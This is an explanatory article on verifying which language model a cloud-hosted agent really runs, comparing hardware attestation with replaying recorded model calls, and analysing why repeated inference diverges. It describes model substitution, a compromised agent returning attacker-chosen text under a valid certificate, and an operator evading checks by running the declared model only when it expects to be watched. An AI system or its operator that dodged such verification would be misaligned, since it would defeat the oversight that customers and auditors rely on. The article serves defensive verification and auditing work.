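# Replaying a declared model to check cloud-hosted LLM agents when hardware attestation is unavailable

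## Cloud-hosted agents, hardware attestation and the idea of replay

A cloud-hosted AI agent is a program on a rented server that repeatedly calls a large language model and acts through tools such as databases, web services and payment systems. The people who rely on it see its messages and actions but not the machine that runs the model, so they mostly have to trust the operator's claim about which model it is. One way to check that claim is replay, which means running the named model again on the recorded inputs and comparing the new outputs with the old ones.

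Suppose a bank hires a firm to screen staff transactions with an agent. An auditor certifies the agent after testing it with model A. Some months later the firm, which operates the agent, quietly switches to model B, which is cheaper or which somebody has altered. The reports arrive in the same format, the agent signs them with the same key, every signature is valid, and the bank's logs look the same as before. The signatures show who sent the reports but not which model produced them.

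*Cryptographically Verifiable Inference Chain for AI Agent Computational Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), a working draft circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force, uses the term "Model Masquerading" for running a different model from the one declared. An operator might swap an audited model for a cheaper one with weaker safety properties to save money. Someone might also change the model's weights (its learned numbers) to remove its guardrails while keeping its name. Model cards and cloud credentials do not help much. A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model, has no cryptographic tie to the model that is running, as *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes. The credentials that cloud platforms issue to running programs identify the software container but not what happens inside it.

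### Inside the agent's loop

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes an application much like the bank's. A compliance agent receives sensitive employee data and writes summaries, and a second agent finds documents for it. The enterprise wrote the control logic, a third party supplies the language model, a cloud company owns the servers, and other firms run tools such as the fraud-scoring service, so no single party can see the whole system.

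The compliance agent works in a loop. Its program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, the user's request and a description of the tools that the model may call. It sends the prompt to the provider, meaning whoever runs the model (sometimes the operator itself). The model returns text, often a tool call such as a request for one employee's trades between two dates. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which returns another tool call or the finished report. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an agent executes whatever tool call reaches it. A coding agent does so with the developer's authority over the machine. Swapping the model can therefore change what the agent does as well as how its reports read.

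This loop consists of separate model calls, each with text as input and text as output. A verifier, meaning whoever repeats the computation, can repeat a single call if they have the exact text that went into the model, without repeating the payment or the database query.

Within a call the model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

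p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature setting. Suppose three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, but about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, so lowering the temperature makes the most likely token more likely still. The software then draws a number between 0 and 1 to pick a token. A draw of 0.70 selects the second token at T = 1 and the first at T = 0.5. At temperature zero, the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest logit. Either way, it appends the chosen token and repeats the process for the next position.

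A generator computes the draws from a starting number, the seed, so they are not truly random, and the same seed gives the same draws. Without a fixed seed, a model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. A verifier can hope to get the same answer twice only if the seed is fixed and the logits come out the same, or nearly so, because one different token early on changes everything the model reads afterwards.

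Records of these calls rely on hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one comma in the data produces a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. Someone who publishes the hash of a prompt has therefore committed to that prompt without revealing it. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a piece of data, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder signed exactly that data.

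Hashes and signatures together let the bank establish which key signed a report and that nobody has edited the report since, but the bank still cannot tell A from B. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, a proposal for certifying and auditing agents, Zhou (2026) writes that "signing proves attribution, not computational fidelity". An operator with a valid certificate can run any model and sign its output.

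### How hardware attestation works

Special hardware can close much of this gap. A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, so that even the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that divides a server among customers) cannot read or modify what is inside. Isolation alone does not show a remote customer which code is running there, so the platform takes a measurement, a hash of the exact software image, as the code loads. A key rooted in the hardware platform then signs a document containing the measurement. This signed document is called the attestation, and a chain of certificates links its key to the chip manufacturer or the cloud platform.

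The attestation document has room for extra data. This matters because an attestation that shows only that a particular image is running somewhere would fit any answer. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) fill the space with a hash of the input and the response, which ties the attestation to one answer. Xie and colleagues describe adding a fresh random number and the enclave's connection key, which tie it to the current session.

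In Krishnan and colleagues' procedure, the remote party follows the certificates to the manufacturer's root, checks that none has been revoked, and verifies the signature. It then compares the measurement with the value expected for the claimed model, and the embedded data with the hashes of the input and output it holds. Jin and colleagues tested this kind of check by tampering with an agent whose safety filter ran inside an enclave. They changed a line of the filter's code in ten trials, a byte of the attestation in a hundred, and the response in another hundred, and verification caught all 210 changes. Producing an attestation took about 100 milliseconds and checking it took about five, though the enclave also slowed the agent's responses by 25 to 38 percent.

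A passed check is strong evidence that a genuine enclave loaded this image and that the image produced this output, though physical attacks and side channels can weaken that evidence. It does not show whether the image is any good. Attestation "proves code identity, not benignity", as Xie and colleagues write, and the measurement is informative only to someone who can rebuild the source code to the same hash and has either audited that code or trusts someone who has. Llama Guard 3, one filter that Jin and colleagues ran, found only 54 percent of the unsafe content in their test data, and attesting that it ran would not raise that figure.

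The enclave that runs an agent may not contain the agent's model. The agent in that experiment called its model, GPT-5.1, through an outside service. The attestation covered the program that made the call, and the program could confirm that it had reached the genuine service, but the attestation did not cover what the provider ran behind that service. Answering the bank's question requires running the model itself inside the protected area, and large models run on GPUs. Bodea and colleagues note that ordinary confidential virtual machines protect the main processor's memory but leave GPU memory and model weights exposed to the hypervisor, so their own system adds GPUs with a confidential mode. The measurement also has to cover the weights, or the measured code has to check their hash, because otherwise a correct image could still load model B.

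### Who could get attestation in late 2026

A customer cannot add hardware attestation from outside. The provider has to run suitable hardware, publish the expected measurement and give customers the attestations. For one multi-GPU configuration, NVIDIA lists particular driver and firmware versions and a main processor with AMD's or Intel's isolation technology. Zhou wrote in March 2026 that the necessary hardware was "unavailable in most current LLM API deployments".

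The supply of confidential computing grew over the year. NVIDIA's third generation of the technology arrived with its Rubin chips, and VentureBeat described the Vera Rubin NVL72, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as the first system to extend the protection across a whole rack. On 21 October, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of frontier models run them on other companies' dedicated servers with hardware isolation and attestation. In November, Rafay Systems announced a joint product with Fortanix that lets smaller clouds sell confidential AI as a service (*Rafay and Fortanix Help Neoclouds, Sovereign AI Clouds and Enterprises Deliver Confidential*, 2026).

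The availability of confidential inference was uneven, though. As recently as June, two Japanese companies, Sakura Internet and Acompany, announced a successful trial of it on NVIDIA H200 GPUs and called it the first with that configuration in a data centre in Japan, according to クラウド Watch's *さくらインターネットとAcompany、ソブリンAIの実現に向け国内データセンターのGPU環境を利用したAI処理の検証に成功* (2026).

In September, the Canadian developer Cohere made the offer closest to what the bank would want. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Model Vault now runs models inside a protected environment that spans both the main processor and the GPU, at no extra charge. A Cohere director told Kerner that every inference returns an attestation report that customers can use to verify the hardware, software and security policies. Kerner found it unclear whether the verification happens on each request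 or only once, when the environment starts up. The difference matters to a customer who worries about a later switch to model B. Cohere also plans to publish the code that serves the models, so that outside auditors can connect the measurement to code they have read.

Much of this serves someone other than the ordinary user of a hosted model. Model Vault is a dedicated deployment for one customer. Confidential Bare Metal lets a developer put valuable weights on someone else's servers. In NVIDIA's account of the related software, the model stays encrypted until the hardware passes attestation and a key service releases the decryption key. That assurance is mainly for the model's owner. Zhou's description therefore still seems about right for shared APIs, though by a smaller margin than in March. By December a bank with enough leverage could ask for attested inference, but it could not count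 on getting it from whichever model its agent called.

Many agents reach their models through a router, a service that presents many providers behind a single address. This makes the problem worse, because the agent cannot tell from outside whether the router passed on the provider's exact response or a substitute. Xie and colleagues built a router whose data path runs in an enclave, so that a client can verify that it relays messages unchanged. They chose this design because clients cannot assume that providers will build anything new for them. They also assume that the provider is honest, so a client still cannot verify which model answered.

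An episode from November 2026 suggests how users learn that a provider has broken its declarations. Over several months, the security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing fake login credentials, and watched for anyone trying to use them. Dragos said at least three providers had suffered breaches, according to the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company, a large router, had dropped three providers and withdrawn "zero data retention" status from 125 endpoints, some of them as a precaution. These failures concerned data handling, and nobody alleged that a provider had swapped a model. But customers could not see whether a provider kept their prompts, just as they cannot see which model it runs, and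 it took a large outside experiment to test the promise not to keep them.

### Replay as a stand-in for hardware

Zhou's proposal sets three requirements for a well-governed population of agents: a certificate that ties each agent to its model and tools, tamper-evident records of what agents send one another, and "inference authenticity". The last means that someone can verify that an agent actually ran its declared model on the recorded inputs. Zhou deliberately leaves the method open. Hardware attestation satisfies this requirement, and so does a cryptographic proof of the whole model computation, which takes around two minutes per interaction in the system that Zhou cites. Where neither is practical, a verifier can run the declared model on the recorded input and compare the result with the recorded output.

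Zhou calls replay a "probabilistic software approximation of TEE" and says the approximation improves with n, the verification budget, which is the number of interactions the verifier replays. Replay is probabilistic because it checks only a sample of interactions, whereas an attestation can cover every execution. If all n replays pass, the verifier can put an upper limit on the share of interactions that would have failed, and that limit falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. A larger n therefore gives more certainty that the outputs match what model A would have produced. An enclave also hides the bank's data from the operator, which replay cannot do however large n is.

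In one of Zhou's tests, an agent in a five-agent pipeline had a valid certificate with the right model name but secretly returned text chosen by an attacker. The certificate and the signed records showed no sign of trouble. Replaying the declared model on the stored input produced text that matched the recorded output at 0 percent of character positions, well below the required 85 percent. This shows that replay can detect something that signatures miss, but the test was about the easiest one could set. The bank's case is harder because model B is competent at the same job as model A, and its reports will look a lot like A's.

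Concluding that the operator runs model A because n replays passed requires at least five premises. Running more replays can't make up for a false premise. It only reduces the uncertainty that remains when all the premises hold.

1. The declaration is fixed. "Model A" has to mean one version with one set of settings, or the verifier does not know what to run. Zhou's certificate records the provider, the model's identifier and its version. For a closed model this is a name and not a hash of the weights, and Zhou concedes that a provider could change what lies behind it.

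2. The records are authentic. An operator who writes its own logs could invent an input that makes the output look right. Zhou's answer is to have the sender of each message sign a hash of it, so that the receiving agent cannot rewrite it later.

3. The computation is repeatable. The verifier needs access to A, the original settings and, where sampling is random, the seed, and A then has to give the same or nearly the same output a second time. Zhou regards this as a precondition for any software check after the fact. The access has to be to the real A, too. If the provider made the swap and the verifier replays through that same provider, the verifier may be comparing B with B.

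4. The comparison separates models. Repeated runs of A have to score high against each other and runs of B have to score low against A, with room for a threshold in between. Where the two ranges overlap, the verifier will either accuse honest operators or wave substitutes through.

5. The sample is representative. The verifier has to draw the n interactions independently from the traffic that matters, and the operator must not be able to recognise them in advance. An operator that runs A whenever it expects a check, and B the rest of the time, will pass however many checks the verifier makes.

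## What is declared, what is recorded and how a replay runs

To run model A again, a verifier needs to know exactly what "model A" means and have the text that went into it. In Zhou's design, the agent carries a certificate that should define the model, and a ledger of signed records helps provide the input text. Both leave gaps that the verifier has to fill from other sources.

### The declaration

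Zhou's certificate is a signed list of fields. Several of them identify the agent, its issuer and the period of validity, and one limits what the agent may access or delegate. A replay uses these three:

- the model binding μ, which consists of the provider, the model identifier and the model version;
- the tool list σ, which gives an identifier, a version, a hash and permissions for each tool;
- the reproducibility commitment ρ, which consists of a level and a configuration.

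The hash covers the source code of an open-source tool, but only the public description (name, version and interface) of a closed-source one. A closed-source tool's code can therefore change without changing the hash.

The level in ρ is full, statistical or none. At the full level, the operator promises that a replay with the same context and seed will give identical output. At the statistical level, the operator promises that CharMatch between the two outputs will be at least θ. CharMatch is the number of positions at which two texts have the same character, divided by the length of the longer text. Zhou sets θ by type of task, from 0.98 for code down to 0.10 for prose. An operator who chooses "none" promises nothing, and the agent's maximum access drops by one tier. One failed replay breaks a full or statistical promise, but successful replays can't prove it, however many there are, because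 it covers every context and every seed.

The ledger records the seed, because the seed can differ from one interaction to the next. Zhou does not list what belongs in the configuration, but it would have to include the temperature and any other sampling settings. The certificate has no field for the system prompt, the instructions that the operator puts before every request. Two agents with the same certificate could therefore have quite different instructions.

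### What a model name leaves open

The weights behind a model name may change. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* distinguishes full model identifiers, each tied to one fixed set of weights, from aliases. The alias claude-sonnet-4-5, for example, pointed to the most recent dated snapshot of that version. If a certificate contains an alias, it refers to whichever model the alias points to on the day of the replay, which may not be the model that produced the record. An undated identifier can also refer to a fixed snapshot, as Anthropic's have since its 4.6 generation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a single snapshot for that model, also undated. In each case, the customer must rely on the company's assurance that the weights do not change.

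The same weights can also be stored at several levels of precision. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, which saves memory and money but slightly changes the logits. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) tested their recording software with a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5 4B on a laptop. A declaration of "Qwen3.5 4B" would fit both that copy and a full-precision one.

The software around the model can also affect a replay. Anthropic warns that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the identifier and weights stay the same, and that this occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. A new filter could have a larger effect. If it blocks a prompt that the old one let through, the verifier will be comparing a refusal with a finished report, even though both requests were sent to model A.

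Prompts can also change on the way to the model. Gateways between customer and model often add default settings, rewrite prompts, insert policy text or redact outputs, according to *AEX* (Guan, 2026). Suppose the firm sends x and its gateway turns this into g(x) by adding a paragraph of policy. The record then pairs x with A's answer to g(x). A verifier who sends x straight to A gets the answer to a different prompt and may accuse an honest firm. Guan proposes signed receipts that would let trusted intermediaries disclose such rewriting, but the receipts cannot prove that there was no hidden prompt or that the service used particular weights.

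Even the sampling settings recorded in a log can be wrong. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, a study of repeated agent runs, Khatchadourian (2026) found that the logs recorded a temperature of zero for Claude models, although the requests had omitted the temperature and the models had run at the provider's default. Someone replaying from those logs would unknowingly have used the wrong temperature, so Khatchadourian recommends recording the settings actually sent alongside the ones requested.

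Zhou advises operators to use temperature zero and fixed seeds where assurance matters, but providers have been withdrawing these controls. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature and two related settings as removed from the API version of 21 October 2026. Earlier API versions reject non-default values for models from Claude 4.7 onwards. In 2023 OpenAI introduced a seed setting, which it said would give "(mostly) consistent outputs", and a fingerprint field that changed when the company altered its systems (*How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter*). A customer's forum post, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, describes the seed as deprecated in the older interface and missing from the newer one. So for a growing number of hosted models, the operator cannot fix the settings that Zhou's procedure assumes.

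### Zhou's ReplayVerify, line by line

The procedure takes a certificate, a ledger record and the original output.

1. It reads the reproducibility commitment ρ from the certificate.
2. If the level is "none", it returns INCONCLUSIVE and stops.
3. Otherwise it runs the model. The model binding, tool list and configuration come from the certificate, and the input and seed come from the record. The result is a reference output.
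4. If the level is "full", it checks whether the reference output equals the original exactly. It returns VERIFIED if so and VIOLATION if not.
5. If the level is "statistical", it computes CharMatch between the two outputs and returns VERIFIED at θ or above and VIOLATION below it.

Nearly all the practical difficulty is in step 3. The procedure refers to the record's input, but Zhou's ledger holds only a hash of it, to protect privacy. During an investigation, the verifier has to ask the parties for the original text and check it against the hash. The certificate likewise holds only hashes for the tool list, but the verifier needs the tool descriptions that went into the prompt. The verifier also needs the system prompt. If the recorded input is only the message that the bank sent, the verifier will be running A without the firm's instructions.

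Steps 4 and 5 establish only that two texts differed by more than the declaration allows, so VIOLATION is a strong word for the result. An honest operator whose model varies more than expected gets the same verdict as one who swapped the model. The procedure also has no branch for a replay that cannot run because the text is missing, the service rejects a setting or the provider has withdrawn the model. INCONCLUSIVE would be the fair result in these cases, but the verifier should count them, because an operator could otherwise avoid any check it might fail by failing to produce the logs.

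### Replaying one agent run

ReplayVerify handles one input and one output, but the bank's compliance agent calls its model repeatedly. For example, if the bank asks it to review employee 4471's trades for the first half of September, the agent makes three model calls, with a tool call after each of the first two.

| Model call | Text that goes in | Recorded output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁: system prompt, tool descriptions and the bank's request | y₁: a call to the trade database for employee 4471, 1–14 September |
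| 2 | x₂: x₁, then y₁, then the database's answer r₁, which includes a purchase of Harrow shares on 9 September | y₂: a call to the restricted list for Harrow on 9 September |
| 3 | x₃: x₂, then y₂, then the list's answer r₂, "restricted since 7 September" | y₃: a report that flags the purchase |

The verifier runs A on x₁, x₂ and x₃ and compares the results with y₁, y₂ and y₃ respectively. It takes the answers r₁ and r₂ from the record instead of querying the database again. It also builds x₂ from the recorded y₁, whatever the replay of call 1 produced. If that replay produces a request for trades up to 15 September, for example, the verifier notes a difference at call 1, discards the new request and tests call 2 on the text that the original model received. A difference at one call therefore doesn't affect the other two comparisons, and the verifier can run the three checks in any order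 or all at once.

Matching outputs show that A would probably have written these calls and this report given these tool results, but not that the database really returned r₁. *Proof of Execution* (2026), a design for verifying agents' actions, likewise describes the fidelity of replay as internal consistency under the recorded context, and does not claim that the outside world still looks the same. Whether the recorded inputs are genuine depends on who signed them.

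The simplest way to have x₂ available is to store it whole. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, defines the state before each step as the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the full message history, which is what a verifier needs. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes a public set of such logs, covering 10,056 agent sessions and 241,674 model calls. Each call is stored with its complete messages, tool definitions and request parameters, so anyone can send the same request again. The sessions average about 24 calls each, compared with three for the compliance agent.

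The alternative is to store only the replies and rebuild x₂ by rerunning the agent's program, substituting a recorded reply for each external call. The replay software must then match each request to the right reply. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) matches model replies by a hash of the entire request, and tool replies by the tool's name and arguments. Chawla and Koul instead number the repeated calls to each model or tool, and their replay stops with an error if the program makes more or fewer calls than in the original run. Numbering helps when an agent makes the same query twice and gets different answers. Rebuilding also requires the agent's program to behave identically given identical replies. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) makes this one of four conditions for faithful replay. The others are a fixed starting configuration, capture of everything that affects the agent's state, and a check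 of each request before the system returns a recorded reply.

Most of this software is for debugging, which usually takes the model's replies from the record as well. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, which puts a proxy between the agent and the network, records every outside interaction and later serves the recordings with the network switched off. In 250 replays across five workloads, it reproduced the runs perfectly. This is useful for finding bugs but gives the bank no evidence about models, because replay is "a lookup, not a re-execution", as the project's own page puts it (Taiwrash, *agrepl*). If model B wrote the recorded replies, agrepl will serve them and report a perfect match. *PACE* (2026), a security framework for agents, distinguishes its ordinary replay, which treats stored model outputs as inputs, from a separate mode that calls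 the model again, which it classes as a "non-deterministic replication".

A model check needs a live model and recorded tools. Chawla and Koul's software can do this, since its user chooses which steps run live and which come from the record. Their tests did roughly the opposite, taking the first model call from the record and running the tool live, to see whether a repaired tool would block a bad action. They also simulated all the model calls, so the perfect repeatability they found over 20 rounds reflects the recording mechanism and is little evidence of how well a real model repeats itself.

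#### Why not rerun the whole agent?

The replay runs each call separately on its recorded input because rerunning the whole agent from the bank's request, though easier, can depart from the recorded path. Once call 1 produces a different output, call 2 receives different text, and everything later may change too. Shah encounters this problem when looking for the step that caused an agent's failure, because redrawing one step also redraws every step after it. Suppose A reproduces each output 95 percent of the time when given identical input, independently at each call. Over 20 calls, a full rerun would follow the recorded path only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 percent of the time, even though A is running throughout. Replaying the calls separately would still match about 95 percent of them.

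In Khatchadourian's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 synthetic data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times in 84 percent of cases, but used the same sequence of tools in only 26 percent. In one case, a record with a negative trade price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only the first also called the tool that escalates the problem to a human. A verifier comparing whole runs would see a serious discrepancy there, even though nobody had swapped anything.

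Live tools add to the problems with a free rerun. The restricted list may have changed since September, and if one of the tools makes payments, the rerun could pay somebody twice. A free rerun is a reasonable test of whether an agent behaves consistently, but a poor test of which model produced a particular record.

### Who is under suspicion

"The verifier runs A" can refer to more than one operation. What the verifier can prove by running A depends on whom it distrusts and whether the weights are public.

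The first case is a bank that suspects the firm operating the agent but trusts the provider of model A. The verifier can open its own account with the provider, send x₁, x₂ and x₃ to the official service, and compare the replies with the record. If the firm secretly used B, the recorded replies will be B's rather than A's. The verifier should go directly to the provider rather than through the firm's reseller. Guan cites an audit of 17 unofficial services that claimed to offer official models, in which about 46 percent of the endpoints failed tests of model identity. If the firm unknowingly bought from such a service, a direct replay could expose the substitution, but it would not show whether the firm or the reseller was responsible.

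If the bank suspects the provider, open weights help a great deal because the verifier can download them and run its own copy of A. The declaration can then specify the precision, the version of the serving software and a hash of the weight files, rather than only a name. The verifier needs the hardware to run A and has to do some work to imitate the provider's set-up. Shah found that a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed seed replays exactly. A busy shared service is less reproducible, so even an honest provider's output may differ slightly from the verifier's.

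Replay mostly stops working when the suspect provider keeps the weights closed. If the provider sells model B to everybody under model A's name, the verifier compares B with B, and however many checks pass, they show only that the service is consistent. Replay could still reveal a change over time, since September's records might fail if the provider switched from A to B in October. But the same failure would appear if the provider had run B in September and then switched back to A, and the verifier has no independent copy of A to distinguish the two cases. To verify which model ran, somebody outside the provider would have to hold the weights, or the provider would have to offer attestation.

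Zhou's protocol fits the first situation. Its threat model assumes that an attacker can compromise agents but not organisations, and the basic protocol depends on the provider's cooperation, which Zhou suggests securing through negotiated replay rights. The same five steps also work with open weights if the verifier uses its own copy in step 3, but they do not work against a dishonest provider of a closed model. Zhou suggests that replay will detect a closed-source provider changing what it serves under a model name if the change affects behaviour, but this holds only for outputs recorded before the change and replayed after it. Zhou's privacy-preserving variant does not help against a dishonest provider either. It proves cryptographically that two hidden texts are similar enough, but Zhou acknowledges that this does not show that the declared model wrote the second one.

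### Zhou's test with seven attacks

Zhou tested the whole system on a research assistant made of five agents, a coordinator and specialists for research, analysis, writing and review. The agents made real calls to Claude models while Zhou staged seven attacks. The system detected all seven. Checks on certificates and tool lists caught five, a broken hash chain revealed an altered ledger, and only the attacker-chosen text described earlier needed replay to detect.

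Model substitution was one of the attacks the certificate checks caught. The certificate named Claude Sonnet 4 but the agent was using Claude Haiku 4.5, so comparing the names exposed the substitution. This works if the agent's software reports the true name of the model it calls. The firm in the bank's example would run model B but name A in every report, so the names would match. None of the seven attacks covers that case.

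It also provides little evidence about false alarms. Zhou reports none in 90 clean runs, but the checks in those runs added only about 10 milliseconds to a pipeline that took a minute. Another model call would take longer than that, so the count probably does not include replays. Some honest replays would fail at the test's threshold of θ = 0.85, since two runs of Sonnet 4 on the same prompt had an average CharMatch of only 0.82 in Zhou's separate study of repeatability.

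### Hidden reasoning and retired models

Many current models write out a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, and providers often return only a summary of it or nothing at all. If x is the prompt, z the reasoning and y the visible answer, the probability of the answer is

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

The record contains x and y but not the reasoning, z. The verifier therefore can't give A the original reasoning and check the answer that follows from it. A has to reason afresh, which can lead to a differently worded answer or another tool call. Three of the four least repeatable models in Zhou's study were reasoning models, although DeepSeek V3, which Zhou does not class as one, also did badly. In an agent's loop, if the service carries the reasoning from call 1 into call 2, the operator's copy of x₂ is also incomplete. A summary of that reasoning is not enough to complete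 it, and a customer who asked OpenAI for fixed model snapshots in *Feature Request* made a similar complaint about using summaries in research. With open weights, the operator can record z in full if whoever runs the model provides it.

Replay is possible only while the declared model is still available. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4, the model declared in Zhou's pipeline, on 15 June 2026, about three months after Zhou's paper came out. Requests for it on Anthropic's own platforms now return an error, so step 3 of ReplayVerify cannot run there. Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service set their own retirement schedules. Anthropic then retired Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. A customer's post, *Clarification needed*, quotes an OpenAI notice that the dated GPT-5 snapshots will shut down on 10 December 2026. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring public models, which leaves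 a verifier some time to work through a backlog. An inquiry that begins a year after retirement may be unable to run a replay even if the records are complete.

An open-weight model avoids the problem because the verifier can keep a copy of the files. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its closed models long term and hopes to make past models available again at some point. Until it does, replaying a Sonnet 4 record after every platform has dropped the model would require Anthropic to run the model specially, and the verifier would have to trust Anthropic to load the right weights.

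## When a repeated model call gives the same output

If the bank's verifier has the right declaration and the complete text of x₃, but gets two different reports when it sends that text to model A twice, then a mismatch between a replay and the record is only weak evidence that someone swapped the model. How often two runs of the same model count as different depends on how consistently the GPU repeats its arithmetic and how closely the outputs must match to count as the same.

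Two runs have bit-identical logits if every score the model computes has the same binary digits both times. If the runs also use the same seed and sampling settings, they will choose the same tokens and produce the same text. Runs can also choose the same tokens when their logits differ slightly. At temperature zero, the software picks the first of two tokens whether their logits are 2 and 1 or 2.001 and 0.999, so most small numerical differences don't change the text. Runs that choose different tokens may still produce similar text, such as two reports that flag the same purchase in different words. Zhou's full level requires identical output, while the statistical level accepts similar text.

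### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. For example, the exact sum of 1000, 4, 4 and 4 is 1012. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds from left to right gets 1004 at each step and rounds it to 1000, so its answer is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, it gets 1000 from the first pair and 8 from the second, and rounds their sum, 1008, to 1010.

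Real formats keep more digits than this, but sometimes not many more. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in FP16, a 16-bit format. Adding 65504, −65504 and 1 from left to right gives 1, but adding the last two numbers first gives 0. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that BF16, another common 16-bit format, stores 1.00012 as 1 because it keeps fewer than three decimal digits. A language model adds thousands of products to compute a single number inside one layer, so the order of addition has many chances to change the result.

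### What changes the order

A provider's server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, because a GPU working on a single request is mostly idle. The batch size changes constantly as requests arrive and finish. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affects a kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the GPU. If the batch contains one request, the kernel splits that request's sum between two processing units to keep both busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If it contains four, there is enough work for each unit to handle whole requests, and the kernel computes ((a + b) + c) + d. With the four numbers above, the bank would get 1010 when the batch contains one request and 1000 when it contains four.

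A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would give the same answers twice. But a customer controls only one of those requests, so from the customer's side the output seems to vary at random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) shows that this variation mostly doesn't come from the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel threads finish, which people often blame. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

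*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested this more widely, on ordinary serving software with no special settings. Repeated runs were almost always bit-identical when the GPU type, software, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs were fixed. The exceptions came from certain kernels for weights stored as integers, in which threads do add to a shared total in whatever order they arrive. Switching to another kernel fixed this for one affected model. Neighbouring requests affected the output only through their number and shape, not their wording.

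Like the batch, a new version of the kernel library can alter the order. In Cankaya's tests, moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for its GPUs, changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing.

The type of GPU also matters, because the order of some additions is built into the chip. Badash and colleagues multiplied two lists of four numbers and added the products. An NVIDIA L40S gave 0, while an A100 gave the right answer, 0.0020. Chips of the same generation tend to give the same results. Cankaya got identical values from an H100 and an H200, and from two versions of the A100, but not from an A100 and an H100.

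Large models often run on several GPUs. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer's weights, and for some operations the GPUs add their partial results together. Using four GPUs instead of two therefore changes how the sum is grouped. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, ran the same prompts on one, two, four and eight GPUs and got different outputs from each arrangement. Pipeline parallelism avoids this by giving each GPU its own complete layers, so each GPU only passes its results to the next.

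Mixture-of-experts models can amplify a small numerical difference. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, according to a score. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can send the token to a different expert, which applies different weights. This routing doesn't create the initial difference. The mixture-of-experts models that Cankaya ran repeatedly under fixed conditions gave bit-identical results, except for one with an affected integer kernel.

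### How a rounding difference becomes a different report

A rounding difference changes the text only if it changes which token the software picks, and that usually requires a near tie. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two runs at temperature zero. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. The two answers therefore continued with different words, and the model computed all later tokens from different text in each run.

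In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again in changing batches, and compared the outputs token by token. Typically hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and for some requests all 512 did. After the first difference, most outputs had almost no further run of matching tokens. Part of this may be due to alignment, since one extra word shifts the position of every token after it, and the two texts could still be similar.

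An exact comparison can fail even when the same model receives the same prompt, as a test by Thinking Machines Lab shows. The lab asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

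If a verifier had used one of these answers as the record and another as the replay, the chance of an exact match would have been at most 77/999, or about 8 percent, because no answer appeared more than 78 times. Under Zhou's full level, the verifier would have accused an honest provider more than nine times out of ten. If the answers had stopped after 100 tokens, every comparison would have passed.

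Longer outputs are much less likely to match because each token is another chance to diverge. If each token independently had a 0.1 percent chance of diverging, a 50-token output would match with probability 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 95 percent, and a 1,000-token output with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent. The compliance agent's two database queries are therefore much better candidates for an exact check than its final report, though this advantage shrinks if the model writes a few thousand tokens of hidden reasoning before each query.

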